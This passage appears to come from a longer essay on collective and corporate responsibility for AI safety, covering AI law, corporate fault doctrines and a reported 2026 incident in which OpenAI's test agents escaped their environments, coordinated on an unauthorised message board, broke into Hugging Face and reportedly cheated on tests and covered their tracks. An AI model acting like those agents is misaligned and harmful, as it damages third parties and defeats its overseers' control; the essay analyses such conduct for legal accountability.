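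Björnsson doubts that people always have a duty to offer to act with others. Suppose that you, Kim and Jo could save a swimmer only together, and that Kim and Jo would refuse whatever you did, though you have no evidence of this. He thinks you had no duty to signal your willingness. Collins says that you did if signalling was no burden, because the others would then know that the failure was theirs alone. When lives are at stake and an offer takes one phone call, the sensible rule is to make the offer.

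The members may instead have to create a body that can act. Schwenkenbecher points out that nobody can be required to guarantee what such a body then does, since she won't control its decisions. The duty can only be to help set it up with the right aim. If the body is a joint board with legal powers, the demand to create it is better addressed to a legislature than to the public, because a legislature already has a procedure and the power to create a board. The case for addressing the public could rest on the "Simple View" that De Haan and Schwenkenbecher (2024) describe in *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group*, on which citizens have a collective duty to create or promote just institutions and each must do his or her part.

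While no such body exists, each party in the trio has its own work to do:

- **Tarn** must halt the run whatever the regulator does. It must also send the details of the attack through a secure channel, offer its engineers' help, and ask for an answer by a certain time. It mustn't treat silence as permission.
- **The staff** have duties as members of Tarn, but they may also be the only people in touch with both sides. An engineer who learns that Tarn thinks the regulator is handling the flaw, while the regulator thinks Tarn is, must tell them both.
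- **The regulator** must read what it receives and say what it will do. If it lacks the power to order a repair, it must warn the grid companies and pass the matter to somebody who has that power.

Tarn and the regulator could also agree on an emergency routine before the next run, with a named contact on each side, a deadline for answering and a rule that the model stays switched off until someone answers. They would still make their own decisions about everything else, so the routine wouldn't make them one agent. The regulator could still investigate Tarn afterwards, because it would have no vote of its own to defend.

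## How organisations are held to safety duties

Suppose the run goes ahead, a hospital loses power, and the regulator wants a court to fine Tarn. The court can do this without deciding whether Tarn is a group agent. It needs only a law that places the duty on Tarn and a rule for when Tarn is at fault.

### How a company comes to owe something in law

Searle's status functions, such as those of police officers and banknotes, depend on people accepting a rule that "X counts as Y in context C". A certain piece of printed paper (X) counts as a five-dollar bill (Y) in the United States (C). Being a company is also a status of this kind, and it too carries rights and obligations. Once Tarn is registered as a company, it may own computers and sign contracts, and it must pay tax and answer lawsuits.

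It is hard to say what object counts as a company. Tarn could replace all its staff, buildings and computers and still be the same company, so none of them is the thing that counts as Tarn. The philosopher Barry Smith pressed this objection against Searle, who accepted in *Making the Social World* that a law can create a company by declaration, without turning any existing object into one. Once the founders file the papers, certain people may act in the company's name, and certain debts belong to the company rather than to them.

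A company's legal personhood does not show that it is a moral agent, because the law can easily give that status to things that cannot weigh reasons. New Zealand, for example, made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Gervais and Nay point out in *The Phantom Agent* that in several US states an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. Such a company could own a data centre and owe damages even if nobody in it could understand why a blackout is bad.

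A company's ability to defend itself in court does little to show that it belongs to the moral community. Morrison and colleagues discuss psychopaths, whom some philosophers exclude from that community. A psychopath can argue about what he did, but moral reasons don't motivate him. A company would be in a similar position if its lawyers answered every letter but its decisions never changed as a result.

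Courts also find that companies "intended" things, but Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law is a tool for allocating responsibility and doesn't describe an inner state. Their description fits contract law better than criminal law. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court held a man to a written agreement to sell his farm, although he claimed to have signed it as a joke, because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested that he meant it. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), however, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had taken old bomb casings from government land, because the trial court had refused to let the jury consider whether he honestly thought they were abandoned. What a person actually believed still matters in criminal cases, which raises the question of what takes the place of that belief when the defendant is a company.

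### Who bears the duty under current AI law

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model. *Article 101* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider of a model powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, try to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it may cause across the EU. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a provider that breaks these rules "intentionally or negligently".

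Three American states place similar duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning one that trains very large models and, with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 (text from AGORA) and New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *S. 8828* (New York State Senate), are largely identical. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, is the only one of the three laws to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the penalties under the Illinois law.

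| | Main duties | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **California SB 53** | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| **New York RAISE Act** (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same, but report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
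| **Illinois SB 315** | Publish and follow a framework; pay for a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three state laws require Tarn to follow its own framework, so they oblige it to halt a dangerous run only if it has promised to. A developer that promises only to "consider" halting faces much less legal risk. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks doesn't depend on a promise in this way, and its fines can be much larger. If Tarn's turnover is €10 billion, the Commission can fine it up to €300 million, while California can seek $1 million per violation.

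New York's definition of a "person" covers individuals, companies and committees, and also any "group of persons acting in concert". Collins would call some such groups coalitions and deny that they can have duties. If two firms trained a model together without a common procedure for making decisions, New York could apparently still treat them as one developer. A legislature can do this because it isn't claiming that the group can make decisions. The Act does require each large developer to name three contacts to receive official inquiries, but it doesn't require the developer to name anyone who must stop a training run.

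The hospital can't sue Tarn under the New York Act, because only the state can enforce it. The Act doesn't affect the hospital's other legal claims, so the hospital could still sue for negligence.

### Whose fault is the company's fault?

The EU's Article 101 contains the word "negligently" but doesn't define how a provider, as distinct from its staff, can be negligent. Courts and legislatures have attributed fault to companies in at least four ways.

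American federal courts use a very broad rule called *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), under which a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court upheld this approach in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), affirming the convictions of the company and an assistant traffic manager who had paid illegal rebates on sugar the railway carried from New York to Detroit. The rule resembles Ludwig's view that organisations act through representatives, since courts attribute the employee's state of mind to the company, which doesn't need a mind of its own. But a court applying the rule doesn't ask how well the company was run, and it can't convict if no employee had a guilty mind.

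A court can also add up what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that. The bank was required to report cash transactions above $10,000 but didn't report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of its employees' knowledge, so if one employee knew the rule and another knew about the withdrawals, the bank counted as knowing both. The appeal court approved this instruction.

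At Tarn, one engineer may know that the model is dangerous and another that the safeguards are inadequate. Combining these facts looks like List and Pettit's premise-based procedure, which can give a group a conclusion that none of its members holds. But Tarn never drew the conclusion, because nobody there put the two facts together. The court combines them afterwards, much as a pollster might combine the answers of strangers. Aggregation makes more sense as a way of holding a company to what it should have worked out than as a description of what it believed. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington was unwilling to let jurors establish a contractor's guilty knowledge by combining what different innocent employees knew.

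English law has traditionally treated only the conduct of a company's most senior people as the company's own. In *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1971), a shop ran out of washing powder at an advertised discount, an assistant put out packets at the full price, and the manager failed to notice. The House of Lords held that a branch manager was too junior for his failure to be Tesco's own. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the rule by making a company guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within his or her authority.

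This approach resembles French's, in which an organisation chart determines whose decisions count as the company's, but it counts only people at the top. It works well against a small firm whose owner does everything. In a large firm, it gives Vera, the executive in charge of training, a reason not to read the test results, because her knowledge would count as the company's.

Australian courts can look at the company itself. Under the Criminal Code of 1995, a company can be at fault because its "corporate culture", which includes rules and practices as well as attitudes, encouraged, tolerated or led to an offence. Of the four, this is the closest to List and Pettit's view that an organisation's judgements depend on its procedures. Tarn's policy of promising a halt without making anyone responsible for it would be evidence against the company, even if every employee had behaved reasonably.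 However, the provision is vague, and Australian prosecutors have seldom relied on it.

The choice between these methods can decide a case. *SB3444* (2026), a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February, proposed to shield a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer hadn't caused them "intentionally or recklessly" and had published its safety documents. If only a senior manager's recklessness counts as the developer's, a large firm with badly organised reporting would nearly always avoid liability. If the firm's practices count too, its bad reporting might itself be reckless.

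### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People, an organisation and AI systems each did something different in this case.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents carried out the intrusion during tests of their hacking ability. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems. Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

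OpenAI had set up the tests and reduced the models' safeguards for them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the intrusion. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI discovered it was responsible for the attack when it asked to have its credentials revoked and learned that they already had been.

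Individuals must have designed the tests, lowered the safeguards and received whatever warnings there were. To blame any of them, an investigator would need to know what each person had seen in May and June. The independent analysis by METR and Redwood doesn't cover those months, because OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

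*Respondeat superior* works badly here because a prosecutor would have to show that an employee intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI says the agents' actions went against the goals of the tasks it had given them. A prosecutor might do better by adding up employees' knowledge. If one team had seen agents using forbidden channels and another knew that the test environment could reach the internet, OpenAI as a whole would be treated as knowing that an escape was possible. But knowing about a risk isn't the same as intending a break-in, so this would support a charge of carelessness at most. Under the senior-manager rule, OpenAI's liability would depend on whether the warnings had reached someone with enough authority to stop the tests.

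The company's own practices are much easier to examine. OpenAI already had guardrails that would have caught the intrusion, but it wasn't relying on them where the agents were running. It plans to centralise its response to incidents, which suggests that the response had been too scattered. One can criticise these arrangements without knowing who was on duty. After the incident, Anthropic checked its own tests and found three intrusions from environments that were unsealed "due to a misunderstanding", a phrase Slabe quotes. A misunderstanding usually involves at least two people, and neither need be much to blame.

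The incident may not have been serious enough to require a report. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state laws arguably didn't require one. Under SB 53, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm above the law's high threshold for a catastrophe. The remaining kind is a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the incident fits that description.

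### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe thinks this gap calls for a new crime. Hugging Face didn't sue OpenAI, so no court examined what OpenAI had done. Instead, it formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which was sensible for a smaller company that depends on the industry.

His model is section 199 of the same British Act of 2023. A large organisation commits an offence if a person associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe's version for AI works as follows:

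1. The prosecution proves that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a certain threshold. It doesn't have to prove that the system knew or intended anything.
2. It also proves that the company developed the system and deployed it, which includes using it internally.
3. The company is then guilty unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions to prevent such harm.

This differs from the British offence more than it may seem to. Under section 199, the prosecution must prove the guilt of a human fraudster. Slabe removes the guilty person, leaving only the harm and the company's precautions to consider. He accepts this consequence and describes the result as a negligence offence in which the company must prove that it took care.

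Others think existing law needs only a repair. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI system's conduct as the firm's own if the firm controls the system and benefits from it, roughly as if the system were an employee. Slabe objects that the quality of a firm's safeguards would then not affect its guilt, and that a court would have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which are hard to prove. The Hugging Face case supports him. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test but may not have considered this cheating, while Slabe himself describes an effort to cheat and to cover their tracks. Diamantis's requirement that the firm benefit is also a problem, since a company hardly benefits when its own systems cheat on its tests.

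Gabriel Weil wants developers to be liable in civil law for the damage their systems cause, however careful they were, as people who keep wild animals are. Slabe has some sympathy for this as a way of compensating victims, but thinks that a criminal conviction should express condemnation, and that it makes little sense to condemn a company that did everything right. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, agree with Slabe that the law shouldn't depend on finding intentions in AI systems. They would hold the firms behind these systems to objective standards such as reasonable care. But their examples come from defamation and copyright, and they compare a harmful AI system to a defective product, which can be dealt with outside a criminal court.

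Slabe's best argument against relying on civil claims is that they need a victim who is willing to sue. That is a good reason for public enforcement, but a regulator can impose a fine without a criminal conviction, as under the EU's Article 101. A conviction adds public condemnation, which is appropriate only if Tarn is the sort of agent that can deserve it. The defence of reasonable precautions is useful here because a company that uses it must show that it has procedures for noticing danger and acting on it, so a company can't escape conviction by having no procedures.

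The proposal has two other weaknesses. First, there is no settled view of what counts as reasonable when a company tests a model for dangerous abilities, although Slabe says that a responsible developer "would have little to worry about". Testers may have to lower a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. OpenAI could defend lowering them more easily than its failure to watch the agents closely enough, and a court would have to separate the two. Second, if the harm threshold were similar to those in the state laws, the Hugging Face intrusion would fall below it, and the new offence wouldn't cover the case that inspired it.

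### When some of the members are machines

The proposals so far treat OpenAI's agents as tools that the company uses. The agents could also be seen as members of the company, doing jobs that people used to do. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox expects organisations to become mixed groups of this kind, and he doubts that we can always blame them as we blame ordinary companies.

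Storrs-Fox starts from the idea that an agent is to blame only if it can grasp moral matters. A dog that soils the carpet can't, and he thinks today's AI systems can't either. A company can, through its human members, and it keeps this grasp even if AI systems take over some of the jobs. But he argues that the company is to blame for a particular action only if it could have applied its moral grasp to that action. In his view, this requires people to play an appropriate part in bringing the action about.

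By this standard, OpenAI may not be to blame for carrying out the intrusion, since 700 agents did that without asking anybody. It can still be to blame for how it set up the tests and for ignoring warnings, because people made those decisions. So even if the agents were members of OpenAI, the strongest complaint would be that it failed to prevent the intrusion, which is the basis of Slabe's offence.

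Storrs-Fox argues that the only group agent at OpenAI may be the mixed group of humans and machines. If so, the human employees don't form a separate group agent that could be blamed, though blaming one might seem simpler. Similarly, a company's left-handed employees don't form an agent, because they have no goals or coordination apart from the company's. They still wouldn't form one if machines replaced all the right-handed staff.

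His view has the uncomfortable consequence that a firm could avoid blame for what it does by taking people out of the process. He concludes that regulators should require humans in the right places, and that AI agents should as far as possible act only as members of groups that include humans. A shorter reply is that somebody decided to take the people out. If Tarn lets a model restart training runs without asking anyone, the hospital can fairly complain about that decision instead of the restart. This reply becomes weaker as machines take over more of the management, because eventually there may be no human decision recent enough to complain about.

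The agents on the message board may also have been a group agent. OpenAI's report, as Slabe summarises it, describes agents adopting one another's goals. Jørgensen and colleagues designed their causal test for this sort of case. Even if the 700 agents passed that test, no law recognises such a group as an agent. If Storrs-Fox is right about today's systems, the group also couldn't understand why breaking in was wrong.

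### Who pays the fine?

When a court punishes a company, people feel the effects. If Tarn pays €300 million, its shareholders lose money, it may cut jobs, and customers may pay more. Pavel joined three weeks before the test results arrived, and his shares could lose value because of a policy he never saw. It seems unfair to penalise innocent people for a fault we have just attributed to the company rather than to them.

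The railway made this objection in 1909, arguing that the fine really punished innocent shareholders who had had no chance to defend themselves. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. It reasoned that companies conducted most business, and that if they were immune from punishment, the government would lose its only effective means of controlling such practices. This shows that punishing companies is useful, but not that it is fair.

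A better reply is that harming someone isn't the same as punishing them. When a court sends a father to prison, his children suffer, but the court isn't punishing them. Shareholders have less to complain about than the children, because they chose to invest, would have kept the profits from an early launch, and by law can lose only what they put in. The reply is weaker for employees and weaker still for customers, who may have had no other supplier.

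Slabe can't use this reply so easily, because he defends corporate punishment by saying that a conviction "reaches through the legal fiction to the humans behind it", meaning the shareholders' capital and the officers' careers. If the purpose is to reach those people, they are entitled to ask what they did. For officers, there is often an answer. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. He hadn't caused the infestation, but he was liable because he had the authority to prevent it and didn't. An officer who was powerless to prevent it would have had a defence. Unlike Pavel, Vera could have ordered a halt.

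Punishing an organisation can harm employees who had no part in the offence. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after staff destroyed documents about its client Enron. The firm collapsed, partly because of the verdict and partly because clients had already been leaving over the scandal. Most of its roughly 28,000 employees in the United States had never worked for Enron, and in 2005 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The case is a good reason not to choose a punishment merely because it is severe.

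Fines can also be too small to deter a firm. Suppose Tarn gains $50 million by letting a run continue and expects the authorities to catch it one time in five. Only a fine above $250 million would deter it, and a $1 million fine would be a minor business expense. But a fine large enough to deter a firm may be more than it can pay without hurting people who had no part in the decision.

The law professor John Coffee offered a way round this in "No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick" (1981). A court could make the company hand over new shares instead of cash. If Tarn has 100 million shares and must issue 10 million more to a fund for victims, the existing owners' stake falls to about 91 per cent, but Tarn keeps the money it needs for wages and safety work. Shares owned by employees such as Pavel would still lose some value.

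Courts can also issue orders that don't involve money. Slabe mentions withdrawing a model, and putting a company on probation while it builds a compliance programme under supervision. A judge could order Tarn to name the people who must halt a run, have them practise it, and report the results to the regulator. This would cost customers little and would repair the procedure that failed. The hospital would still need compensation, which Tarn can owe whether or not anyone punishes it.
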